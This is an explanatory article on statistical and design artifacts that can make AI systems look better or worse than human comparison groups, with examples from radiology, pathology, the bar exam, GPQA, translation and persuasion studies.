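# Statistical artifacts that make AI look better than human comparison groups

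## What a comparison between AI and humans measures

A human baseline is the measured performance of a group of people on the same task an AI system is given. Researchers use baselines to judge whether a system's raw score, such as 90% on a set of X-rays, is worse than, equal to, or better than human performance. The result depends on the design of the comparison as well as on the abilities of the two sides, and some common designs produce a gap, called a comparison artifact, even when the abilities are equal.

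Suppose a program and a typical specialist each read 90 of every 100 chest X-rays correctly. A research team recruits two specialists and two first-year trainees, and the trainees read 80 of 100 correctly. The four doctors average 85, so the team announces that its program outperforms doctors by five points. The arithmetic is correct, but the gap comes entirely from including the trainees, since the program is only as accurate as the specialists.

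A bigger study would not fix this. With 200 specialists and 200 trainees, the doctors would still average 85, and the result would only look more certain. The measured gap is the sum of the true gap, the bias and the random error. Random error comes from which people and cases happen to be in the sample. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many readers and cases would halve it. A larger sample does not remove bias, because bias shifts the result in the same direction every time.

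### The parts of a comparison

The team in the example could correctly have claimed only that its program beat a group that was half trainees. The claim comes first because everything else in a comparison has to match it. The other parts are, in order, the people, their working conditions, the cases with their answer key, the score, and the statistical test.

Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, warned that adding non-experts can lower the human average and make the algorithm look better, as in the example. For general-purpose AI, the right comparison group is less clear. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose dropping the single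 human average and rating each task by the share *p* of the world's population that could do it. Their difficulty level is −log(*p*) to a base B, so with a base of 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2. Nobody has tested the world's population, so the team uses a language model to extrapolate from samples such as the PISA and TIMSS school tests.

Researchers often don't report the conditions people worked under, such as time, tools, instructions and screens. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks (standard test sets) for AI systems that handle images and text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, one states a time limit for the people, and one states the screen resolution. Readers of the other reports cannot tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes per question.

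The cases determine what kind of work the study samples, and the answer key determines what counts as correct. Two known sources of bias are an answer key that comes from the same readers being tested and a test set that the AI may have seen in training. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) includes 25 articles on generative AI in which nobody outside the developers knew what the training data contained, so overlap with the test set could not be ruled out.

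The statistical test should reflect how the data arose. A published commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* describes a study in which 11 radiologists read many of the same 50 cases and generated more than 16,000 findings. The study's test treated every finding as independent. But findings from the same animal resemble each other, as do findings from the same radiologist, so the data held far less information than 16,000 independent observations would. According to the commentary, the study probably overstated its statistical significance.

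Some problems with comparisons between AI and humans are easy to fix by reporting how the comparison was done. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, how long they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. It also asks developers with no human baseline to explain why. In that field, inflated or deflated scores can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a model's danger.

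### Three meanings of "human-level"

"Human-level" can refer to claims of very different strength. In medicine, the weakest is that a system scored at least as well as the particular people it was compared with on a particular test. A much stronger claim is that it would do as well as competent professionals at work, with their usual time, equipment and knowledge of the patient. The strongest is that it could replace those professionals, which also depends on how it would handle the rest of the job and what happens to patients afterwards.

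Software for diagnosing childhood cataracts was less accurate in a randomised trial than in an earlier, non-randomised test. Nagendran and colleagues report that its diagnoses were 98% accurate in the earlier test but 87% accurate in the trial, which involved 350 young patients in Chinese eye clinics. Senior consultants in the trial were 99% accurate. The software's accuracy in choosing between surgery and follow-up fell from 93% to 71%, compared with 97% for the consultants. The software was faster, taking 2.8 minutes per diagnosis against the consultants' 8.5, and patients were slightly more satisfied with it. A hospital considering replacing consultants with the software would have to weigh all these trial results rather than rely on the earlier 98%.

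Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They note that language models now routinely beat people on licensing examinations, but that researchers still know little about how those results carry over to clinical practice.

Testing AI as a replacement for doctors also requires a different experiment from testing it as an assistant. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) separates studies of AI working alone, which bear on whether it could take over part of the reading, from studies of doctors with and without AI, which bear on whether it helps them. Of the 21 studies it covers, 11 tested AI alone, six tested assistance and four did both, but none measured patient outcomes.

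### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Medical comparisons need at least two numbers per reader, because a reader can err in two ways. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader calls negative. The table gives counts from a study by Cao and colleagues, as reported in the systematic review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*.

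| | Condition present (76 cases) | Condition absent (3,629 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| AI: positive | 70 | 198 |
| AI: negative | 6 | 3,431 |
| Local radiologists: positive | 25 | 25 |
| Local radiologists: negative | 51 | 3,604 |

The AI's sensitivity is 70/76, or 92%, and its specificity is 3,431/3,629, or 94.5%. The radiologists' figures are 33% and 99.3%. The review lists the result as "AI superior (sensitivity)", which is correct but covers only sensitivity. The radiologists have the higher accuracy, the share of all cases called correctly, at 98% to the AI's 94.5%. But accuracy is a bad measure here, because a reader who declared every patient healthy would have got 3,629 cases right, the same number as the radiologists.

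A sensitivity and specificity pair is called an operating point, and it reflects caution as well as skill. A reader who starts flagging more cases will catch more disease and raise more false alarms without getting any better at telling diseased cases from healthy ones. Most diagnostic programs output a number for each case, and the developers choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

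A doctor who answers only yes or no gives a single point on an ROC plot. In the table, the radiologists' point lies at a false positive rate of 0.7% and the AI's at 5.5%. One ROC curve could pass through both, in which case the two would be equally skilled and the radiologists more reluctant to flag. The simplest textbook model, which assumes bell-shaped scores of equal spread for healthy and diseased cases, gives an AUC of about 0.92 for the radiologists' point and 0.98 for the AI's. So the AI was probably better at telling diseased cases from healthy ones, but by much less than the sensitivities of 92% and 33% suggest. When there are several doctors, their points also have to be combined, and *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) argues that averaging sensitivity and specificity separately favours the AI.

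A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For the AI's sensitivity, which rests on 76 diseased cases, it runs from about 84% to 96%. For its specificity, with 3,629 healthy cases, it runs from about 94% to 95%. These intervals cover only the luck of which cases turned up. If the researchers want to generalise from a few doctors to doctors at large, the luck of which doctors turned up counts as well, and Oakden-Rayner and Palmer found that studies almost always leave it out. They reanalysed CheXNet, a pneumonia detector whose developers had reported a significant win over four radiologists. The system's AUC was 0.77. The radiologists' estimated AUC was 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83 that comfortably includes the system's score. (They had to read the radiologists' results off a published graph, so the figures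 are approximate.)

A non-significant difference also does not prove that the AI and humans perform equally well. In another study from the point-of-care review, by Berg and colleagues, a radiologist found all 56 diseased cases and the AI found 53. The radiologist wrongly flagged 90 of 702 healthy cases and the AI wrongly flagged 148. The review lists the AI as "noninferior", with a P value of 0.10 from a test that compares AUCs. A P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference, so 0.10 means only that the test did not detect one. To show noninferiority, researchers have to set in advance how much worse the AI may be and then rule out a larger deficit. Treating a non-significant result as equality favours whichever side performed worse, which here was the AI.

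### The 2020 review and its successors

The best-known count of such problems is by Nagendran and colleagues, who searched for medical imaging studies from 2010 to June 2019 that compared deep learning systems with at least one expert clinician. Deep learning systems learn patterns directly from labelled images. The search found 81 non-randomised studies, with a median of four experts and five clinicians of any kind. Only nine were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the comparison before collecting the cases, and only six of those took place in working clinics.

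The abstracts made stronger claims than this evidence supported. Of the 81, 61 described AI as at least comparable to clinicians: 23 called it superior, 13 "comparable or better", and 25 comparable. Two described it as not superior. None of the 23 that claimed superiority added that prospective trials were still needed. The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 studies (72%) at high risk of bias on PROBAST, a checklist for studies of prediction models. This rating reflects how a study could have gone wrong and does not establish that the 58 results were wrong. The reviewers also note that PROBAST was designed for conventional prediction models.

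The systems tested in these studies are now outdated. Later studies are not obviously better, although no later review covers quite the same kind of work. Takita and colleagues applied PROBAST to 83 studies of generative AI in diagnosis, published up to June 2024, and rated 63 of them (76%) at high risk of bias. Only 17 of the 83 included doctors for comparison. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues classed 18 of the 21 radiology studies they reviewed as retrospective, even though they had restricted part of their search to clinical trials.

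Groups of human readers remain small too. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 review, gives a median of 5.5 readers per data set. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer studies, gives a higher figure, a mean of 12 clinicians per model, but the groups ranged from one to 109, and a few large groups raise a mean.

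The number of randomised trials has grown. Nagendran's team found two with published results. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 19 prospective randomised trials that used real patient data, though only among 4,609 studies. Language models beat people in 33% of the review's 1,046 head-to-head comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had.

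To judge a particular study, readers need to know which side each flaw favours and by how much, which a count of flawed studies doesn't show. Takita and colleagues give some idea of the sizes involved. The AI models were 0.6 percentage points behind non-expert doctors, a negligible gap, and 15.8 points behind experts, with an interval from 4.4 to 27.1. The two figures come from different studies, so the contrast is rough, but it suggests that the choice of doctors can change the result by more than most of the gaps that make headlines. The overall risk-of-bias rating made no detectable difference to how accurate the AI appeared (P = 0.92).

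Other flaws favour the humans. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits the gap between the AI that academic papers test and the AI available when they appear. It divides this gap into the effects of the model's age, the choice of a weaker model from the same family, and the settings, each of which would normally make AI look worse than it is. A win over a fair sample of experts is therefore more convincing if the model was out of date. When a current model beats a group that mixes experts with trainees, readers need the experts' separate scores to tell whether it also beat the experts. In Nagendran's review, 41 of the 45 studies with mixed groups allowed readers to separate out those scores.

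## Choosing the people AI is compared with

The claim a result can support depends on which people the AI is compared with. Beating high-school students at physics is no evidence that a program could do a physicist's work, and a program that loses to the world's best physicist may still be better at physics than almost everyone else.

A sample of the general public supports claims about typical adults. Students are still in training, so their scores are a poor guide to how practitioners would do. Generalists, such as family doctors, are a fair comparison for their own work but a weak one for cases they would normally refer to someone else. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, raise this objection to a study in which 21 generalist physicians averaged 20% on unusually difficult published cases. A claim that AI could take over specialist work requires a comparison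 with specialists in that work. In coding, that means a project's own maintainers rather than contractors new to it. A claim that AI exceeds human ability requires a comparison with the best people available, such as superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) rather than forecasters from the general public.

A weak comparison group often shows as a mismatch between a paper's abstract, which refers to "humans" or "experts", and its methods section, which describes students, the researchers' colleagues or online workers. Another warning sign is a percentile with no stated population. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, is clearer about its comparison group, which consisted of 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers, with average ages of 17, 23 and 28. A model that matched these 36 people would have matched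 a young, educated group rather than adults in general.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to identify the test takers used for this comparison. OpenAI had given no source for the figure. The closest thing to a source was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam, and it mentioned only a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration".

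The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so Martínez used charts from Illinois, which ran a similar exam. GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, meaning it is higher than 90% of candidates' scores. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Of the 710 candidates in Illinois in February 2021, 426 were repeating the exam, and repeaters do much worse. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-timers.

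The table gives GPT-4's estimated percentile against four groups. Its score is the same in every row.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Those who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. For the other two, Martínez had to estimate how scores are distributed. He assumed a bell curve, took the average for first-timers (287.6) from official data, and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. On this curve about 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So GPT-4 beats (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45%, of those who pass. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its results section gives 45%.)

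Which row to use depends on the claim. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez recommends first-time candidates for most purposes, and those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. That last comparison slightly understates GPT-4's standing, because it includes only passing scores and some people who scored just over 270 would score below 270 on a second attempt.

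Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result almost exactly, but questioned the essay score because the graders had departed from the official procedure. He also found that worked examples and a more tailored prompt raised GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy from 75.7% in the original test to 79.5%. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion. These percentiles don't describe current models, which are far stronger than GPT-4.

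### GPQA and "PhD-level" science

Companies often call a model "PhD-level" based on its score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and GPQA's developers had two other specialists in the same field and three skilled non-experts answer each one. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average, but got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The specialists, who held or were working towards a PhD in the field, got 65%.

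The non-experts were specialists with PhD-level training in other fields, not ordinary members of the public, so a chemist might be attempting a physics question. They scored 34%, little better than chance. A model that does well in all three sciences has a breadth that few PhD holders have, even if it is no better than a specialist in any one of them.

The specialists' 65% also depends on things other than their knowledge. They disagreed with the question writer 35% of the time, and in about a quarter of those cases they later recognised that they had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. Some of the remaining disagreements came from flawed questions, and some from gaps in the specialists' knowledge.

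Most reported scores are on a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. The developers chose questions that the specialists had answered correctly, with a few exceptions for obvious slips, and that most of the non-experts had got wrong. This makes the original answers useless as a human baseline for Diamond. The specialists' score would be too high because questions were included partly for having been answered correctly by them. The non-experts' score could not exceed one in three because at least two of the three had to be wrong on each question. The 65% comes from the whole collection before filtering, but Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* prints it beside models' Diamond scores.

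A fair human baseline for GPQA Diamond needed new participants, and OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that its o1 model beat them, but didn't give the number of experts or how long they had. The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a news report reposted by Human Progress as *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. On a single attempt, o1's scores ranged from 93% in physics to 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

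Models have since moved well past all these human scores, so it no longer matters whether the right figure for experts is 65%, 70% or 74%. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, the highest result that Artificial Analysis lists. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because the leading scores, at about 95%, leave little room for improvement.

The important issue now is how much of a scientist's work the questions cover. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, scored 92% on GPQA. On *FrontierScience*, it scored 77% on olympiad-style problems but 25% on research tasks written by PhD scientists. Newer models may do much better, but the contrast shows that a model could be "PhD-level" on exam questions while doing poorly on research tasks. The choice of people also matters more on narrower tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, virologists answered questions from their own specialities.

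### When people judge the output

In the bar exam and GPQA comparisons, people answer the same questions as the AI. In other studies, people judge the AI's output, and inexperienced judges can miss differences that an expert would notice. This makes the AI's work and the human work look closer in quality than they are, which favours whichever is worse.

In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. They hired bilingual crowd workers, who saw isolated sentences and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately each translation conveyed the meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation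 68.5, pooled over three rounds of rating on one set of sentences. In three more rounds, each on a different set, the human translation scored higher than each of the team's three research systems, but never by a significant margin, so these results also counted as parity.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the same human and machine translations. When the translators judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine in 103 of 189 cases that were not ties, a result that chance could easily explain. When they saw whole documents, they preferred the human translation in 104 of 178 cases, a statistically significant result. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three different names, an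 inconsistency that even an expert cannot notice when seeing one sentence at a time.

Expertise seems to matter once judges can see the context. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) showed judges the sentences in order, with the surrounding sentences. Two professional translators rated the human version significantly higher than Microsoft's. Three bilingual researchers with no translation qualifications also preferred it, but not significantly. The professionals also agreed with each other more, though with so few judges the difference could partly reflect the individuals. Toral and colleagues also found that half of the Chinese text in the test was a translation from English, which may be easier to translate back. The human translation was significantly better only on text originally written in Chinese.

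These results concern a 2018 system that translated each sentence in isolation. Language models can now read a whole document before translating it, so they won't necessarily make the same mistakes.

The choice of judges can also affect the comparison. In the 2024 study *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery asked people with little experience of poetry to tell poems by famous poets from imitations by ChatGPT. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that readers preferred the AI poems because they were simpler and easier to understand. The results are good evidence of what casual readers like, but no poets or critics judged the poems, so they are weak evidence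 of how those groups would rank them.

### When AI beats the strongest people available

Replacing a weak human comparison group with a strong one does not always reverse the result. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and several groups of people try to change participants' minds about British policy issues in typed conversations. They measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with those of participants who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Ordinary participants are the right judges because the claim is about persuading them.

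| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | UK-representative sample of online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers among 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

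The AI beat both elite debaters and randomly selected laypeople, but its lead over the laypeople was nearly twice as large. A study that tested only laypeople would therefore have overstated the AI's advantage over elite debaters, though it would have been right about who won. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. When 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching based on the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching on the same basis. None of the researchers' estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

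The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than laypeople who had won through the tournament. Experience in a related job does not guarantee skill at the task being tested, and typed chat with strangers may not draw on what canvassers do best. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested canvassers from the firm on raising money for Save the Children, which the firm had done for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the non-political chat, the canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

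The AI's advantage depended on speed and length. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had faded to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The researchers add that experienced salespeople, politicians, or someone the listener already knows and trusts might do better than the people they tested.

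### Scales based on whole populations

Each of these studies compares AI with one or a few groups, and no single group can represent humanity. Romero and colleagues propose scales that would instead compare AI with the world's population. They use a language model to rate how much each question from existing school and reasoning tests requires each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. They also give a language model the question, the success rate of the people tested, and descriptions of those people and of the world's population. It then estimates how many people worldwide would succeed, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language and for what adults forget after leaving school.

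The researchers checked the method by using a subgroup's results to predict those of the whole sample, and the best versions had small errors. On the resulting scales, current AI models score higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities, which would be hard to see from a single "human-level" score.

The check shows that the method can extrapolate between groups that took the tests, but not that the estimates are right for the billions of people who never took one. A skill also counts as advanced on the scales if few people have it, whatever the reason. Few people can read a chest X-ray, largely because few have trained to do it. A high level would show that an AI system has a rare skill, but a hospital would still need to compare the system with radiologists.

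### Questions about recruitment, qualifications and exclusions

What a comparison between AI and people shows depends partly on where the researchers found the people and whether anyone checked that they were good at the task. Tournament results and track records are direct evidence of skill, while job titles and degrees are only indirect evidence. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* also covers features of recruitment that could bias the sample. For example, volunteers from the developer's staff may be unusually skilled or unusually familiar with the test.

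Readers need to know whether the human group's qualifications match the questions. "PhD" is too vague for a test like GPQA, where a doctorate in the wrong science helped little. If people judged the output, readers also need to know the qualifications of both the judges and the people who produced the human version.

The human average can depend on whom researchers exclude and when they decide to. *GAIN* (2026), a test of decision-making, has a baseline of crowd workers aged 23 or over with work experience, and excludes students and full-time homemakers. Its results therefore describe a narrower group than all adults. The researchers also included dummy questions that told people which answer to pick, to catch those who were not reading. Suppose attentive people average 90% on a test with four options per question. If one person in ten clicks at random and is not removed, the human average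 drops to 83.5%, and an AI system that scores 87% appears to beat humans. But removing people because they scored badly would inflate the human average, so researchers should set the exclusion rules before they see the scores.

Participants who drop out can bias a comparison in the same way as participants the researchers remove. In two of the persuasion studies, people talking to a human were more likely than those talking to the AI to leave before giving their final opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left, and the AI was still more persuasive.

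## Time limits, tools, interfaces and pay

Even well-chosen experts can score below their usual level if researchers give them too little time, take away the tools they normally use or pay them in a way that rewards haste. Developers usually run an AI system in the set-up they built it for, so poor test conditions tend to lower only the human scores.

### Pathologists with and without a deadline

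CAMELYON16 was a 2016 competition to build software that detects whether breast cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Its organisers tested 32 algorithms on 129 lymph node slides, 49 of which contained cancer. They gave the same slides to 11 pathologists with a time limit of about two hours, and to one other pathologist with no limit.

| | Total time | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 11 pathologists with a limit (average) | 2 hours | 0.810 |
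| One pathologist without a limit | 30 hours | 0.966 |
| Best algorithm | not recorded | 0.994 |

The best algorithm beat the 11 pathologists with a time limit by a wide and statistically significant margin. It was only 0.028 ahead of the pathologist with no limit, and their confidence intervals overlap. The pathologists with a limit rarely raised false alarms (their specificity was 98.5%, against 98.7% for the one without), but they missed a lot of cancer (their sensitivity was 63%, against 94%). Most of what they missed was small. They caught 93% of the cases with deposits of at least 2 mm, but 38% of those with only smaller deposits.

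However, the result without a time limit comes from one pathologist, who may simply have been better than the other 11. Those 11 varied widely under the same time limit, with AUCs from 0.738 to 0.884. The pathologist without a limit also worked differently, marking every deposit on a computer screen, while the others used microscopes and gave each slide a single confidence rating. The competition therefore can't show how much of the difference came from time.

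The time limit itself was not unreasonable. The organisers tried the task on four pathologists before setting the limit, and they didn't penalise people who exceeded it. The limit allowed about 56 seconds per slide. In a later hospital trial, *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, pathologists working without AI took about 49 seconds per slide, although this figure comes from only 12 timed sessions with two pathologists.

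The pathologists had only one slide per patient and could not order a second stain that makes tumour cells easier to see, which was a bigger departure from normal work. In the Netherlands, where the 11 pathologists worked, this stain is mandatory before a node is declared free of cancer. The organisers used it to settle the difficult cases in the answer key. CAMELYON16 is therefore good evidence that the best algorithm beat a pathologist's first look at a slide, but not that it beat the final diagnosis a patient would get.

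### Missing reference works and unfamiliar software

Without reference works, a test of professional judgement becomes partly a test of memory. Microsoft's study of AI diagnosis, for example, barred doctors from using search engines. Some AI systems have built-in references. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a version of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, that draws on clinical guidelines and drug formularies. Doctors compared with such a system need the same documents, or not knowing a fact they would normally look up will count as a lack of ability.

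Unfamiliar software can also lower scores. In *A New Artificial Intelligence-Based Method for Identifying Mycobacterium Tuberculosis in Ziehl–Neelsen Stain*, eight pathologists and trainees looked for tuberculosis bacteria in 60 tissue samples, both on digital scans and on glass slides. None had more than 18 months' experience with scans. Six were more accurate on glass, one was more accurate on scans, and one did equally well on both. On average they got 85% right on scans and 89% on glass, though with so few readers and samples the difference is uncertain. The AI got 59 of the 60 right, which beat everyone's score on scans but only tied the best score on glass.

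### AMIE and the text-chat consultation

In an earlier test of AMIE, described in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), AMIE and 20 primary care physicians (family doctors) consulted with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. All the consultations took place by typed chat, which was an unfamiliar way for the physicians to consult. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

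The researchers warn that doctors rarely consult by live text chat and that the study "should not be regarded as representative of usual practice". An earlier version, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), reports that the doctors had two practice sessions but no formal training, while AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated chats. The doctors also couldn't rely on tone of voice or body language when typing. AMIE's replies were much longer, which may have made it seem to take more care over the patient.

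These problems probably affected the empathy and communication ratings more than the diagnosis ratings. To find out why AMIE's diagnoses were better, the team gave it transcripts of the doctors' consultations. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own consultations, and more accurate than the doctors' own. So the doctors had got the information they needed by typing, and AMIE made better use of it. But this check was graded automatically, and AMIE's lead was clear only when at least the first four diagnoses on each list were counted. The doctors listed about five on average, while AMIE could list ten. In the specialists' ratings, AMIE was ahead even on the first diagnosis.

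### The "laboratory effect"

Doctors may also work differently when they know that no patient depends on the answer. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms (breast X-rays) that they had first read in the clinic. They compared each radiologist's decisions in the two settings about whether to call the woman back for more tests. The radiologists did significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035), and their performance varied less from one radiologist to another. If this held in general, a comparison that tested radiologists in a laboratory would underestimate them.

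A later study found no such drop. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. They therefore set no time limit and gave ten expert readers the same information in both settings, except in one condition that left out the patients' earlier mammograms. In four of 15 comparisons, a reader's overall accuracy was significantly higher in the laboratory than in the clinic, and it was significantly lower in none. Readers' laboratory decisions matched their clinical ones least when they did not have the earlier mammograms.

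Part of this improvement may come from how Soh and colleagues chose the cases. The reader had missed up to half of the cancers in each set in the clinic, and a second reading of those could only match or improve on the first. Readers may also have tried harder because they knew researchers would check their answers.

Where people take a test seems to have little effect on their scores. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 readings of mammogram test sets by 335 Australian radiologists, some done at workshops and some at the radiologists' own workplaces, and found no significant overall difference between the two settings. Together, these studies don't support applying a standard correction to human scores just because the test took place in a laboratory. Checking what the readers had to work without is a better way to judge whether their scores are too low.

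### Fatigue and pay

Fatigue is a normal part of many jobs, so a fair comparison doesn't have to remove it. But reading 100 difficult cases in one sitting may tire people more than a working day would. Researchers can split the session and give each person the cases in a different random order so the same cases don't always come last. They can then check whether scores fall towards the end.

Pay affects how much care people take. Suppose a worker gets 20p for each correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. Answering carefully takes a minute per question and gives 90% accuracy, which earns 18p a minute. Clicking at random takes five seconds per question and, with four options, is right a quarter of the time. That gives three correct answers a minute and earns 60p, more than three times as much.

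Paying by the hour removes the reward for haste, but gives people no financial reason to try hard. Adding a bonus for scoring above, say, 80% on the whole set would fix this, because random clicking would almost never earn it. Bonuses for speed are riskier, because people may submit work without checking it. This risk applies to the tests of human programmers run by METR, an AI evaluation organisation that has rewarded speed as well as success.

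### How viewing conditions change a human baseline

The *HumanVQA* audit found that benchmark reports rarely give enough detail for readers to spot such problems. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline, 28 didn't say how many people took part. The researchers stress that this is a gap in documentation and that the original studies may have been careful.

They then measured how much the missing details can matter. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and varied how long people saw the image and whether they saw the question first. In the main online study, 100 people answered 240 questions each. The table shows the percentage they got right, where guessing would give 50%.

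| | Question after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 0.08 seconds | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| Image shown for as long as the person wanted | 75.8 | 81.0 |

Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat the people who had the briefest look and didn't know the question in advance. Only six beat those who knew the question and could take their time. So seven models were above or below "human level" depending only on how the researchers showed people the images.

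The full 14-point range probably exaggerates the uncertainty in ordinary baselines, because few benchmark developers would show people an image for less than a tenth of a second. The five-point effect of seeing the question first, when people had as long as they liked, is a more realistic estimate. Models normally receive the question and image together, so the researchers recommend showing people the question first and letting them set their own pace.

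Even that doesn't measure the best people can do. On V\*, a benchmark for finding small details in large images, people scored 61% under these conditions, compared with 99% in the benchmark's original report. The two studies used different sets of questions and answer formats, but a likely reason for the gap is that people in the new study couldn't zoom in. Whether a model that scores 90% appears better than people depends on which of these scores it is compared with.

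### When conditions should be identical

Whether people and AI should work under the same conditions depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model interprets images better than people do, both sides should get the same images, questions and scoring, and people should be able to see the details the model receives. If the claim is that AI would do a job better, each side should work as it would in that job. Radiologists would have the patient's earlier scans and pathologists could order extra stains, while the AI would have its usual speed and software.

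The AMIE text-chat study was fair in the first sense, since both sides had to type. It would also be a realistic test for a clinic planning to offer typed consultations, provided its doctors had time to get used to them. It is much weaker evidence about doctors who see patients in person.

Identical rules can still favour one side if researchers wrote them with that side in mind. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of AMIE that questions patients and writes up the case for a supervising doctor, but may not give patients a diagnosis or individual advice. The doctor decides what to tell the patient. The researchers put human clinicians under the same restrictions, and AMIE did better across 60 simulated cases. Among the clinicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than doctors on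 many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of work and had more years of experience. The researchers say their study "likely underestimates clinicians' capabilities".

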